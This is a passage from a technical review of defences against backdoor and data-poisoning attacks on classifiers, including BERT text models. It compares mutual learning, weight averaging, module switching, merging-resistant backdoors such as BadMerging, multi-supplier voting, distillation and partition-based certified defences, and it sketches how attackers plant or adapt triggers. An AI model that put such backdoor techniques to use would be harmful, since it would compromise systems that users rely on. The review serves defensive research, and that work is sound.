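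In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images labeled "truck" really do show trucks, so the remaining scores do not indicate a different true class. Ignoring the label still helps because the second model gets no further training that connects the trigger with "truck".

Non-target training is a weak defence on its own. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, it lowered the average ASR from 94.4% to 78.3% and clean accuracy from 91.1% to 89.6%. The exception was Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, whose ASR fell from 100.0% to 45.9%. The step adds roughly 70% to the training time, because it takes about a third as many passes through the data as ordinary training and each pass takes about twice as long.

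The two models then train together on the clean set, in what Huo and Wolter call mutual learning. The non-target model is the student and the standard model is the teacher, but both keep changing:

L(student) = α × KL + (1 − α) × CE

L(teacher) = D + β × CE

CE is the usual error on the correct labels. KL measures how far the student's scores are from the teacher's, and reducing it teaches the student the standard model's more accurate behaviour on clean images. D is the squared difference between the two models' responses, summed over their intermediate layers. Reducing it moves the teacher towards the model that the poison has affected less. The defender keeps only the student. Huo and Wolter set α to 0.6 and β to 2 for all experiments. They chose these values on CIFAR-10 with the same six attacks, using the score that combines changes in ASR and clean accuracy, so the CIFAR-10 results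 may somewhat overstate how well the defence works.

### How much the second model adds

Huo and Wolter tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, which has 43 classes of German traffic signs. Three of the six attacks changed the labels of 10% of the training images. One added a patch, WaNet warped the image, and BPP reduced its range of colours. The other three were clean-label attacks that poisoned 80% of the target class: Turner and colleagues' method; Refool, which adds a reflection; and Narcissus, which uses public images to design its trigger. Refool failed on CIFAR-100 even without a defence, so the averages for that data set cover only the other five attacks. Every defence had clean data equal to 5% of the training set.

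| Average ASR / clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.4% / 91.1% | 77.8% / 97.0% | 83.9% / 71.6% |
| Retraining on clean images | 13.2% / 84.4% | 30.5% / 97.1% | 5.6% / 59.8% |
| NAD, one teacher | 12.0% / 86.9% | 25.1% / 97.0% | 3.3% / 60.8% |
| NT-ML | 3.3% / 88.0% | 3.8% / 96.6% | 3.9% / 66.3% |

The two lower ASRs for plain retraining on GTSRB and CIFAR-100 are averages of the results for each attack. Huo and Wolter report 35.1% and 9.1%, which do not match those results.

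Most of the reduction in ASR comes from the clean data. On CIFAR-10, plain retraining lowers the ASR by 81 points and NT-ML by 91. NAD lowers it by only 1.2 points more than plain retraining, although its clean accuracy is 2.5 points higher. Li and colleagues had found a 30-point gap between the retrained copy and the student, but they used a smaller network and adjusted NAD's main setting for each attack, which may explain part of the difference. The benefit of distillation itself is therefore uncertain, even with a single teacher.

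NT-ML's advantage over NAD on CIFAR-10 comes mainly from Turner and colleagues' attack, which NAD left at an ASR of 44.9% and NT-ML reduced to 1.9%. On the other five attacks, ASR averages 5.4% for NAD and 3.6% for NT-ML. FT-SAM, which retrains a single model to correct unusually large weights, averages 3.0% on those five but left Turner and colleagues' attack at 81.4%. Non-target training had already halved that attack's ASR before mutual learning between the two models began. NT-ML's consistency helps a defender who does not know which attack was used, but much of it could come from a better starting model.

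On GTSRB, NT-ML beats NAD by a wide margin, but so do two defences that repair a single model, fine-pruning (average ASR 11.2%) and FT-SAM (8.5%). On CIFAR-100, NAD has a slightly lower ASR than NT-ML, but NT-ML's clean accuracy is 5.5 points higher. NT-ML's lead is clearest when the clean set is reduced to 1% of the training data, where several other defences leave some attacks with an ASR of around 80%.

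Huo and Wolter tested whether teaching in both directions matters. When only the non-target model learned from the standard model, clean accuracy and ASR were both high. When only the standard model learned from the non-target model, both were low. With mutual learning, where each model learned from the other, ASR was low and clean accuracy was better. This suggests that one suitable teacher is enough to suppress the backdoor, and that updating both models mainly protects clean accuracy.

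The experiment changes the direction of teaching but always uses two models, so it does not measure what the second model adds. Huo and Wolter do not report retraining the non-target model alone on the clean images, which would show how much of the result it can achieve without a partner. They also do not let two ordinary retrained copies teach each other, which would separate the benefit of mutual learning from that of non-target training. A fair test of a defence like BDEKD would keep the clean data, the student and the amount of training fixed, and compare three different teachers used together against each teacher alone and against three copies retrained by the same method.

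## Averaging the weights of backdoored models

A defender can combine several networks into one by averaging their corresponding weights instead of distilling them. The resulting network is the same size as each original, so classifying an image takes no more computation than with one model, whereas voting requires running every model.

This works only if the networks are compatible. They need the same architecture, and their weights must also correspond. Reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's answers. Two networks trained from different random starting points can therefore use different neurons for the same job, and their average may be useless. The problem mostly disappears when both are fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model, meaning that each began with its weights and then trained further on some task.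 The internal responses of the averaged network are then close to the average of the two networks' responses. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, derive a limit on the difference:

difference ≤ α(1 − α) × λ × d² / 2

Here α and 1 − α are the two models' shares in the average, d is the distance between their weights, and λ is the greatest curvature of the network's response along the line between them. Doubling the distance quadruples the limit. Averaging closely related models is therefore a little like taking a soft vote inside the network, and one model's very strong response to a trigger could still dominate.

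### A path between two backdoored models

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, joined two backdoored networks with a curve rather than a straight line:

w(t) = (1 − t)² w₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² w₂

The weights of the two models, w₁ and w₂, stay fixed. A third set of weights, θ, determines the shape of the curve between them. Each value of t between 0 and 1 gives a complete network on the curve. To train the curve, the defender repeatedly picks a random t, measures that network's error on clean images and adjusts θ to reduce it. The defender then keeps the network at one point on the curve.

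Both models had learned from the same poisoned data, in which 10% of the images had a white block in the bottom right corner, so they shared a trigger, which is the worst case for a vote. Zhao and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and compared the path with retraining on the same clean images. The path results below are for t = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and t = 0.2 on SVHN.

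| ASR / clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| First model (t = 0) | 99.9% / 85% | 99.8% / 94.6% |
| Second model (t = 1) | 98% / 87% | 99.8% / 92.3% |
| Path, 2,500 clean images | 1.1% / 88% | 2.5% / 96% |
| Retraining, 2,500 images | 1.5% / 84% | 14% / 96% |
| Path, 250 images | 3.3% / 77% | 4.3% / 89% |
| Retraining, 250 images | 1.9% / 74% | 63% / 89% |
| Path, 50 images | 2.5% / 63% | 16% / 82% |
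| Retraining, 50 images | 2.8% / 46% | 60% / 76% |

The path removed the backdoor more reliably than retraining but did not always preserve clean accuracy better. On CIFAR-10, retraining already removed the backdoor, and the path's advantage was in clean accuracy. On SVHN, its advantage was mainly in ASR. The experiments on the two data sets also used different types of network, and the pattern changed when Zhao and colleagues swapped the networks. With the other network on CIFAR-10 and 250 clean images, the path had an ASR of 2.3% and a clean accuracy of 77%, while retraining had an ASR of 20% and a clean accuracy of 83%.

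Most points between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9 had a low ASR, while clean accuracy was usually lowest near the middle. A defender would therefore prefer a point near one end, but cannot check whether the backdoor is gone without knowing the trigger. An attacker can exploit this by training a whole path on poisoned data and releasing only its two ends. In a test of this attack, the defender's new path, trained on 2,500 clean images, still reached an ASR of 3.8% with 90% clean accuracy at t = 0.27. However, the safe part of the path shrank to roughly the middle half, so a defender who chose t = 0.1 might have kept the backdoor.

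### How much the second model matters

At t = 0.1, the formula gives the first model a share of 81%, θ 18% and the second model 1%. The second model also affects θ, because θ has to produce accurate networks along the whole curve. But the repaired network is mostly the first model plus θ, which was trained on clean images, so the method is closer to an unusual form of retraining than to averaging two models.

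The controls don't show how much the second model contributes. One control added random noise to the weights of each backdoored model, scaled to the difference between the two models' weights. On CIFAR-10, this left the attack success rate at 91% to 97% and reduced clean accuracy to between 21% and 24%, so moving the weights in a random direction is not enough to remove the backdoor. The baselines did not include a plain average of the two models, which would have separated the effect of combining them from the effect of the clean images.

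Zhao and colleagues also proposed a version for a defender with only one model, who retrains a copy and then connects the original to it. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe this form of the path defence in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* and found that it usually failed when given clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The averages below cover eight attacks, each at two poisoning rates, on each data set. ImageNet100 is a set of larger photographs in 100 classes.

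| Average ASR / clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.5% / 93.2% | 81.2% / 82.9% |
| Path defence | 73.8% / 93.2% | 83.3% / 85.0% |
| Two-stage symmetry connectivity | 5.5% / 90.5% | 4.2% / 78.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the path defence brought the ASR below 15% in only one of 16 settings, an ordinary patch with 5% of the data poisoned, which was also the setting most like the original experiment. On ImageNet100, the only ASR below 15% was for an attack that had already failed without a defence. These results show that the success against a white block does not carry over to other triggers, but they don't rule out a better outcome with two separately trained models.

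Peng and colleagues attribute the failure to the model and its retrained copy being too close together, so that the networks on the path between them also keep the backdoor. Their defence, two-stage symmetry connectivity, moves the ends of the path apart by reordering the neurons in a copy of the backdoored model. The copy produces the same outputs as the original, but its weights are far away. The defender trains a curve between the two on clean images and takes the network at t = 0.4, which has lost much of the backdoor and some accuracy. The defender then reorders that network's neurons to match the original and trains a second curve to recover the accuracy. Three rounds of this, with a little retraining between them, gave the results in the table.

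This lowers average clean accuracy by 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on ImageNet100. It also shows that a path can work without any diversity among the models. The models at both ends have the same backdoor and make the same mistakes, so the improvement must come from where the path runs and from the clean images used to train it.

### Plain averages

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, did without the curve and the clean images. They simply took the mean of n models' weights:

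W = (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ) / n

Averaging might work because it shrinks the weight changes that create backdoors. As a rough approximation, suppose that planting a backdoor adds a change b to a model's weights. Averaging that model with n − 1 others that lack that backdoor reduces the change to b/n. If the others have backdoors with different triggers, those changes shrink by the same factor.

All of Arora and colleagues' experiments used language models, so they are only indirect evidence about images. Most used BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive, with 20% of the training data poisoned. For a trigger made of rare words, the backdoored model had an ASR of 100%. Averaging its weights with those of one clean model reduced this to 59.3%. Averaging them with those of four other backdoored models, each with a different trigger, reduced it to 17.3%, and adding a clean model to those five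 reduced it to 12.7%. A model that was never backdoored had an ASR of 8.6%, which suggests that little of the backdoor remained. Clean accuracy stayed at about 93%.

The number of models mattered more when the clean ones were trained on other data. Arora and colleagues averaged the same backdoored model with clean models trained on reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon. With one clean model, the ASR was between 78.0% and 99.5%, depending on the model. With two, it was between 22.3% and 53.8%, and with all three, it was 13.1%. Clean accuracy with all three was 91.1%, compared with 92.5% for the backdoored model alone.

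A backdoored model can influence the average more than a clean model with an equal share. When the backdoored model had trained for nine passes through the data and the clean one for three, their average had an ASR of 67.3%, much higher than for other combinations. Longer training probably moves the weights further from the pretrained model, which makes b larger. An attacker can train for as long as they like, so a defender with only two models is at a disadvantage.

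### Images and shared triggers

*Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested plain averaging on pairs of vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Individually, the backdoored models had an ASR of 84.7% to 99.9% and an average clean accuracy of 98.5%. The table gives the ASR of each trigger after combining two models.

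| Models combined | Plain average | Module switching |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and WaNet | 13.7% and 10.6% | 12.3% and 10.5% |
| Patch and BATT | 10.1% and 42.9% | 10.2% and 32.6% |
| Patch and PhysicalBA | 39.6% and 39.5% | 18.5% and 18.4% |
| Clean model and PhysicalBA | 10.1% | 10.1% |

A clean model had an ASR of about 10% in these tests, so an ASR near 10% means the backdoor is effectively gone. Plain averaging effectively removed the backdoor for some pairs of models but left a substantial backdoor in others. It did not reduce clean accuracy, which was between 98.7% and 99.0%.

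The merging rule also made a difference. Merging the patch-trigger model with the WaNet model using DARE, another rule, left the patch trigger with an ASR of 83.3%. Arora and colleagues found only small differences between three merging rules on text, but DARE was not one of them.

The third pair is the most informative. PhysicalBA disappeared when averaged with a clean model but survived when averaged with the patch model, and the two triggers had almost identical ASRs under every method. This suggests that the models had learned similar triggers, so the average kept much of what they shared. In the rough calculation, if k of the n models contain the same change b, the average keeps kb/n, which is all of b when every model contains it.

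Arora and colleagues assumed that the other models were either clean or had different triggers. In later text experiments, Li, Arora and colleagues averaged groups in which some models shared a backdoor, and found that this protected no better than averaging fewer models. Zhao and colleagues removed a trigger common to both models, but they trained the path between them on clean images, which plain averaging does not use.

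Module switching, the alternative in the table, copies each part of the new network from one model or the other. A backdoor usually depends on several layers working together, and mixing layers from different models can break that connection. In a two-layer network, averaging keeps half of each model's backdoor change in both layers, whereas switching keeps all of one model's change in the first layer and all of the other's in the second. For a simplified two-layer network, Li, Arora and colleagues prove that switching moves the output at least as far from the two backdoored models, on average, as averaging does.

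Switching would achieve nothing if both models had the same weights, but two models trained separately on the same trigger may store it in different places. A search that takes about 2.6 hours decides which parts to switch, and its result can be reused for every model with the same architecture. The defender also needs 20 to 50 clean images per class to choose among the possible combinations.

### Backdoors that survive merging

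Unlike the attackers in these experiments, the one in *BadMerging* (2024) was trying to defeat averaging. This attacker contributed a single model without knowing which other models the defender would use or how much weight each would get. The backdoor still worked in the merged model.

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, averaged one backdoored model with nine clean ones trained for the same task. All were image classifiers based on CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with written descriptions. An ordinary patch backdoor almost stopped working after averaging, with an ASR of 0.2% on CIFAR-100 and 0.3% on a hundred-class version of ImageNet. The BadMerging backdoor had an ASR of 27.3% on CIFAR-100 and 84.0% on the ImageNet version, and a stronger version of it developed by Pawlak and colleagues reached 97.2% and almost 100%. Clean accuracy was about 89.7%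 on CIFAR-100 and 85.9% on the ImageNet version, whichever backdoor was used.

Nine clean models out of ten are a less safe majority than they seem, because all ten come from the same pretrained model and inherit its weaknesses, so their errors on triggered images are not independent. Pawlak and colleagues found that triggers exploiting such a weakness still worked when every model in the merge was clean. The main experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which the attacker poisoned a CIFAR-100 model to attack a classifier of car types, is consistent with this. The car classifier alone, which had no poisoned training data, already gave the attacker's label to 79.3% of triggered images. Merging it with the poisoned model and four others raised this to 98.4%.

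Averaging is possible because the models share a starting point, which the attacker also exploits. Adding more clean models from the same source does not remove this weakness.

### Defences for merged image classifiers

Pawlak and colleagues tried subtracting the backdoor. The defender plants a simple white-square backdoor in their own model, subtracts the weights of a clean version to find how the backdoor changed them, and subtracts a multiple of that change from the merged model. This can work on an unknown backdoor if that backdoor changed the weights in a similar direction. A variant with a different simple trigger did slightly better, lowering the ASR of the BadMerging backdoor from 27.3% to 16.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 84.0% to 65.3% on ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by no more than 0.3 points. Against the stronger backdoor, the ASR remained at 89% or higher.

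These tests merged models for a single task. As *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) points out, earlier work on averaging as a defence had the same limit. Engineers also merge models for different tasks, to get one network that can do them all:

θ(merged) = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the pretrained model, θᵢ is the model for task i, and λᵢ sets how much of that model's change to include.

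Zhu and colleagues developed a defence for this case called linear feature path minimization (LFPM). The defender first looks for internal responses that can change the merged model's prediction but aren't needed for ordinary classification, and learns an image pattern that activates them. They then train a new model, starting from θ₀, to classify images correctly despite this pattern. Because the last step is to average the new model with the merged one, the training covers mixtures of the two as well as the new model itself. The method needs clean images but not the attacker's trigger, and Zhu and colleagues used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet.

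The test used a merge of six CLIP-based classifiers, one of which carried the BadMerging backdoor. SAM and PAM are training methods that search for weights where small changes hardly affect the error.

| Defence | ASR on the car task | Clean accuracy, average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 63.6% |
| Subtracting a backdoor | 64.2% | 42.9% |
| SAM | 10.0% | 40.6% |
| PAM | 4.4% | 46.7% |
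| LFPM | 0.5% | 58.7% |

LFPM was clearly the best of these. When the attacker designed the backdoor to evade it, the ASR rose only to 2.4%, with clean accuracy at 57.1%. Against LoBAM, an attack that trains only a small set of additional weights, LFPM's lead was much smaller. PAM had a slightly lower ASR (3.1% against 3.8%), and LFPM had slightly higher clean accuracy (54.5% against 52.2%).

Clean accuracy fell by five points on average, but the loss varied widely between tasks. Accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-100, on pet breeds and on a set of scenes. It fell from 62.2% to 45.7% on satellite images and from 43.1% to 33.3% on German traffic signs. One likely reason is that the defender's ImageNet photographs resemble the images in the first three tasks much more than those in the last two. If so, a defender would need clean images from every task the merged model has to perform.

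Merging itself reduced clean accuracy far more than the defence did. The six separate models had an average clean accuracy of 83.2%, about 20 points higher than the merged model before any repair. Averaging models trained for the same task caused no such loss in the CIFAR-10 tests, so the loss here comes from using one set of weights for six tasks. A defender who can run six networks would keep that accuracy by leaving them separate, and would also prevent the poisoned model from affecting the other five tasks.

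## Voting among seven backdoored models from different suppliers

Models that are kept separate don't need to share a pretrained starting point, so a defender can buy them from unconnected companies. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, suggested outsourcing a task to several companies that do not collude, such as Microsoft and Google, and taking a majority vote. The reasoning was that even if all the companies returned backdoored models, they would be unlikely to have picked the same trigger. The survey included no experiment to support this. Heydari and colleagues later tested the idea with seven simulated suppliers, each of which delivered a backdoored model.

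### The seven suppliers

Heydari and colleagues ran the experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They set aside a fifth of each training set for validation and gave each supplier a random 40% of the rest, which is 19,200 images from MNIST or 16,000 from CIFAR-10. Any two suppliers had about 40% of their images in common. Each supplier stamped its own trigger on 1% of its images (160 for CIFAR-10) and changed their labels to the target class. It then trained a ResNet-34, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, trimmed to suit small images.

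The attacks used four kinds of trigger: a solid square, a checkerboard, a patch of random pixels and a faint overlay of another picture. Each supplier received one kind at random, with random settings such as size, position and intensity. All seven had the same target class, the digit 0 on MNIST and "airplane" on CIFAR-10. This favours the attackers, because models fooled by the same image then vote for the same wrong class. On CIFAR-10, Heydari and colleagues also made three of the triggers about 75% alike, to imitate suppliers that happen to use similar triggers, but did not explain how they measured the similarity. They left the MNIST triggers unrelated.

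### Hard and soft votes

| ASR / clean accuracy | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.0% / 99.4% | 2.9% / 85.3% |
| Average of the seven members | 100.0% / 99.0% | 90.6% / 76.3% |
| Soft vote | 17.2% / 99.5% | 12.0% / 83.9% |
| Hard vote | 5.6% / 99.5% | 5.1% / 83.1% |

Both votes removed most of the backdoors' effect, and the hard vote did better on both data sets. The CIFAR-10 models varied more than the MNIST ones, with attack success rates from 76.4% to 99.5% and clean accuracies from 72.9% to 78.8%.

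The ASR of each vote is an average over the seven triggers. Heydari and colleagues stamped the test images with each supplier's trigger in turn and counted how often the vote gave the target class. An attacker who uses one trigger can count on only one vote in seven, since the other six suppliers planted different triggers. The set-up is therefore not the worst case, although they describe it as one because every model has a backdoor. The worst case would be seven models that had all learned the same trigger, which they did not test.

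The earlier calculation for seven members with a shared trigger therefore does not apply. The hard vote's ASR depends mainly on how often a trigger works on the six models that were not trained on it. On MNIST, where a trigger almost always works on its own model, the attacker usually needs three more votes. If the trigger worked on each of the other six models independently 16% of the time, the hard vote's ASR would be 5.6%, which matches the table. The average would be the same if one trigger succeeded on 39% of images and the other six triggers never did. Heydari and colleagues report only the average, which does not distinguish between these cases, although the difference would matter to a defender.

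Voting also improved clean accuracy over the individual members. Heydari and colleagues describe a noticeable drop on CIFAR-10 because they compare the votes with the clean model, which trained on all 40,000 images, two and a half times as many as each supplier had. The members are a better comparison for someone choosing between one supplier and seven, and both votes were at least four percentage points more accurate than the best member. The hard vote removed about 29% of the average member's errors, compared with about a fifth in Ju and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because these members had trained on different samples and so made more varied mistakes.

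The experiment does not show whether the backdoors themselves lowered the members' clean accuracy, because it includes no clean model trained on a 40% sample. All the CIFAR-10 networks were weak by current standards. Heydari and colleagues trained them on a laptop for 15 passes through the data, and even the clean ResNet-18 reached only 85.3% accuracy, against 95.0% for the one Qiao and colleagues used. Heydari and colleagues report only one set of seven models per data set, so differences of two or three points in ASR may be due to chance.

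### Why averaging the scores does worse

As in the earlier three-member example, a very confident member can outweigh several hesitant ones in a soft vote. Suppose that k of the seven members give the target class a score of 1, and that the others, on average, score the true label higher than the target class by d. The target class wins the soft vote when

d < k / (7 − k)

When the vote averages the seven models' probabilities, one model that puts all its probability on the attacker's label outvotes the other six if they favour the true label over it by less than 0.17 on average. This threshold rises to 0.40 with two such models and 0.75 with three. In a hard vote, where each model's top label counts equally, two such models lose to the other five as long as those five agree, even if their margins are small.

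A trigger can lower the other members' confidence even when it does not activate a backdoor, because it covers or blurs part of the picture. The clean CIFAR-10 model classified 85.3% of clean images correctly but only 76.7% of triggered ones, and most of its extra mistakes put images in classes other than the target.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, explain why a backdoored model is so confident. Pictures of birds differ in species, angle and lighting, but the trigger is much the same in every poisoned image. The network overfits to the trigger, which raises the target class's score and lowers the others.

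For a simple linear classifier, they also calculate how strongly the trigger must affect the scores. Suppose the classifier labels every training image correctly, scoring the labelled class at least τ above every other class. On a clean training photograph of a dog, "dog" then leads "truck" by at least τ. Once the attacker adds the trigger and relabels the photograph as a truck, "truck" must lead "dog" by at least τ. The trigger alone must therefore shift the difference between the two scores by at least 2τ, twice the minimum lead on a clean training image.

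Deep networks are not linear, but the pattern is regular enough to help detect backdoors. Both MM-BD and a contest-winning detector described in *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) flag a model if its highest possible confidence is unusually large for one class.

Hard votes have also done better against some adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network, whether or not it has a backdoor. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) combined three networks trained to resist such changes. With the networks' scores summed, the ensemble classified 51.9% of the attacked images correctly. Two of the networks were right on about 66% of those images and the third on 48.8%, so the weakest network's scores were shifting the total towards the wrong class. A majority vote of the three networks reached 57.4%, even against attacks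 designed for voting.

Averaging can still work better in other conditions. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024) found that switching from averaged scores to a hard vote lowered robustness by 2% with three members and 1% with seven. Those attacks were adversarial examples transferred from other models, which may produce fewer of the very confident mistakes that make averaging fail. Against the seven suppliers' backdoors, the hard vote was clearly better. On CIFAR-10 it lowered ASR by 6.9 points and clean accuracy by 0.8 points, and on MNIST it did not lower clean accuracy.

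### Triggers that carry over

The case for buying from several suppliers rests on non-transferability, the term Li, Ma and colleagues (2021) use in *NTD* for the idea that a trigger has no effect on a model unless someone has planted the same backdoor in it. The MNIST results support this for clean models but not for models with other backdoors. The clean model never gave the target class to a triggered image, but the hard vote did so 5.6% of the time. For that to happen, at least three of the six models that had learned different triggers usually have to choose the target class too.

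This fits the finding by Qiao and colleagues that a backdoored model responds to a whole range of triggers, including some very different from the original. The range may be especially wide on MNIST because the corners of the images are nearly always black, so a network could learn to associate almost any bright patch there with the label "0". If so, two suppliers who chose unrelated patches would have accidentally planted overlapping backdoors.

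Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, observed something similar within a single model. They trained it on one trigger after another and found that some triggers activated the backdoors of others. For one pair, the ASR was 93.7% in one direction and 79.2% in the other. The ASR of an ordinary patch trigger, which had fallen to 45%, returned to 100% after the model was trained on a different trigger. They suggest that the triggers have similar pixel patterns. This is weaker evidence about separate suppliers, because the model had been trained on several of the triggers by the end.

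Heydari and colleagues provide a further hint in heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that contribute most to a model's output. For each data set, they took one supplier's model and applied all seven triggers to a single test image. The area around the trigger contributed most every time, although the model had trained on only one of the seven. However, a heat map does not show which label the model gave, and one image per data set is a very small sample.

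Testing each model with the other six suppliers' triggers would directly measure how often triggers carry over between models. Heydari and colleagues define this cross-trigger ASR and explain why it matters, but they report no results for it. Their other figures allow a rough estimate for the three similar CIFAR-10 triggers. If each of these always activated all three models, the attacker would start with three votes and win whenever at least two of the other four models missed the true label. If those models are 76% accurate and err independently, that would happen on about 24% of images. These three triggers alone would bring the average ASR across all seven triggers to about 10%, twice the 5.1% they measured. So the similar triggers probably carried over only part of the time.

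The similarity of the triggers also mattered less than one might expect. The hard vote's ASR was slightly higher on MNIST, where the triggers were unrelated, than on CIFAR-10, even though some of the attacks' apparent success on CIFAR-10 was ordinary error. But the two data sets differ in too many other ways for this to be a fair comparison. A better test would compare similar and unrelated triggers on the same data set.

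Two stronger attacks remain untested. Someone who knew several of the triggers could stamp them all on one image, each in its own place, and gain a vote from each corresponding model. Four triggers would usually be enough for a majority. An attacker could also publish poisoned images that several suppliers then collect for training. Their models would share a trigger without any collusion, and buying from more suppliers would not help if they all used the same data.

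### Distilling the votes into a small model

The vote requires running seven networks for every image, so Heydari and colleagues distil them into one, using a trusted clean set of 4,800 digits or 4,000 photographs. The method averages the seven models' logits, the raw scores that a network produces before converting them to probabilities. The paper's introduction describes combining the networks' parameters, but the method combines only their outputs, so the suppliers could use different architectures.

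There are two steps. The defender first trains an intermediate model, another ResNet-34, on the clean images with this loss:

L = α × T² × KL + (1 − α) × CE

CE and KL have the same meanings as in NT-ML, with the averaged logits as the teacher. The temperature T divides both sets of logits before they become probabilities. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, so the less likely classes count for more. Flattening also shrinks the KL term, and the factor T² compensates for this. The weight α sets how much the suppliers' models count compared with the true labels. In the second step, the defender trains a smaller student model, a ResNet-18, with the same loss and images but with the intermediate model as its teacher.

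Averaging logits carries little risk here, because the defender averages them only on clean images, where no trigger is present to make one member dominate, and does not use the suppliers' models after training. On triggered images, it could be even riskier than a soft vote, because logits, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

| ASR / clean accuracy | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard vote | 5.6% / 99.5% | 5.1% / 83.1% |
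| Intermediate model | 0.1% / 98.9% | 2.6% / 68.6% |
| Student | 0.1% / 98.9% | 5.4% / 66.8% |

On MNIST, distillation almost eliminated the attack and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points compared with the hard vote. It worked poorly on CIFAR-10. The 2.6% that Heydari and colleagues give as their main CIFAR-10 result belongs to the intermediate model, which was 14.5 points less accurate than the hard vote. The student model, which they propose to deploy, had a slightly higher ASR than the hard vote and was 16.3 points less accurate. Its advantage is its smaller size, with 2.8 million weights compared with 57.4 million for the seven suppliers' models together.

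The backdoors were probably gone from both distilled models. The intermediate model classified 60.3% of triggered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the student 58.2%. If their errors were spread evenly across the nine wrong classes, they would label 4.4% and 4.6% of those images "airplane", respectively. The measured ASRs of 2.6% and 5.4% are close enough that ordinary errors could explain them.

The seven suppliers' models may not have contributed anything to this result. The intermediate model appears to start from random weights, and it trains only on clean images. A network trained on the same images and their true labels, without a teacher, would also have no backdoor. Heydari and colleagues do not test one, although they could have by setting α to zero. They also do not report the values of α or T they used, so readers cannot tell how much weight the suppliers' models had.

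A network trained from scratch on clean images alone might have done nearly as well. In the neural attention distillation experiments, such networks reached 61% to 65% accuracy with 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, so with 4,000 they could plausibly come near the intermediate model's 68.6%. MNIST is much easier, and 4,800 digits could well be enough to reach about 98.9% without the teachers.

Heydari and colleagues blame the low accuracy on CIFAR-10 partly on the size of the clean set and expect a larger one to help. It probably would, but it would also help a network trained without teachers. The clean set is already a quarter as large as each supplier's training set. It was also drawn from the same pool of images as those training sets, so each supplier had trained on about 40% of it, and about 97% of its images were in at least one supplier's training set. A real defender's clean images would probably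 be new to the suppliers, which could make their models' scores more or less useful for teaching.

Distilling a single supplier's model would be another useful comparison, since *INK* (2023) lists distilling a backdoored teacher on trusted data as a defence by itself. If one teacher gave the same result as seven, the defender would not need the other six. Seven teachers might still be safer against suppliers who prepare for distillation. *BackWeak* (2025) describes an attacker who builds a teacher so that its backdoor passes to the student, and averaging that teacher with six others could weaken the effect. The experiment does not test this because the seven suppliers used only ordinary triggers.

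A defender with thousands of clean images can also repair a supplier's model instead of training a new one. Neural attention distillation used fewer images, and its student model starts with the backdoored network's weights, so the student keeps most of what that network learned from the supplier's much larger data set. Heydari and colleagues propose repairing each of the seven models with an existing defence before combining them, but leave this for future work.

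## Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data

Buying models from several suppliers doesn't help if the same poisoned images reach all of them. A defender who controls the training can prevent this by splitting the training set into separate parts and training one model on each. A poisoned example then reaches only one model and can change only one vote. Levine and Feizi (2020) used this idea in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA) and proved that, for each test image, the defender can calculate how many training examples an attacker could add or remove without changing the ensemble's answer.

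### Splitting the data

The defender chooses the number of partitions, k, and assigns each example to one of them with a hash, a fixed calculation that turns an example into a number. Levine and Feizi add up an image's pixel values, divide by k and take the remainder. With k = 50, an image whose pixel values add up to 391,234 goes to partition 34. The defender trains one network on each partition, and a hard vote among the networks decides the label.

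The defender must assign each training example to a partition based only on the example itself. If the defender cut the list of training images into k equal blocks, one image inserted near the start could push others across every boundary and change the data of all k members. A network trained twice on the same images must also give the same answers. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the images in each partition before training and give each member its own fixed random seed. Using different seeds slightly improved the ensemble's clean accuracy in most of their tests.

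### Why a few poisoned examples cannot change the vote

Suppose an attacker adds or removes a total of r training examples. Each change affects one partition, so at least k − r of the k partitions stay the same. The networks trained on those partitions also stay the same and cast the same votes, so at most r votes can change.

The most harmful change to a vote moves it from the leading class to the closest rival. The leader loses one vote and the rival gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. After r changes it has shrunk by at most 2r. The certified radius for the image is therefore:

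radius = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

Here n₁ is the number of votes for the leading class and n₂ the number for a rival. In a tie, the class that comes first in the list of labels wins, so t is 1 if the rival comes before the leader and 0 otherwise. The defender applies the formula to every rival and takes the smallest result.

For example, suppose 50 members cast 30 votes for "dog", 12 for "truck" and 8 for other classes. Changing nine votes can at worst produce a 21 to 21 tie. If "dog" wins ties, the prediction stays "dog" and the radius is nine, but if "truck" wins ties, the radius is eight.

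Replacing an example counts as two changes: removing the original and adding the altered version. The two versions can have different pixel sums and so belong to different partitions, in which case the replacement affects two members. A radius of nine therefore covers nine added images but only four existing images that the attacker has stamped with a trigger.

### What the guarantee covers when there is a trigger

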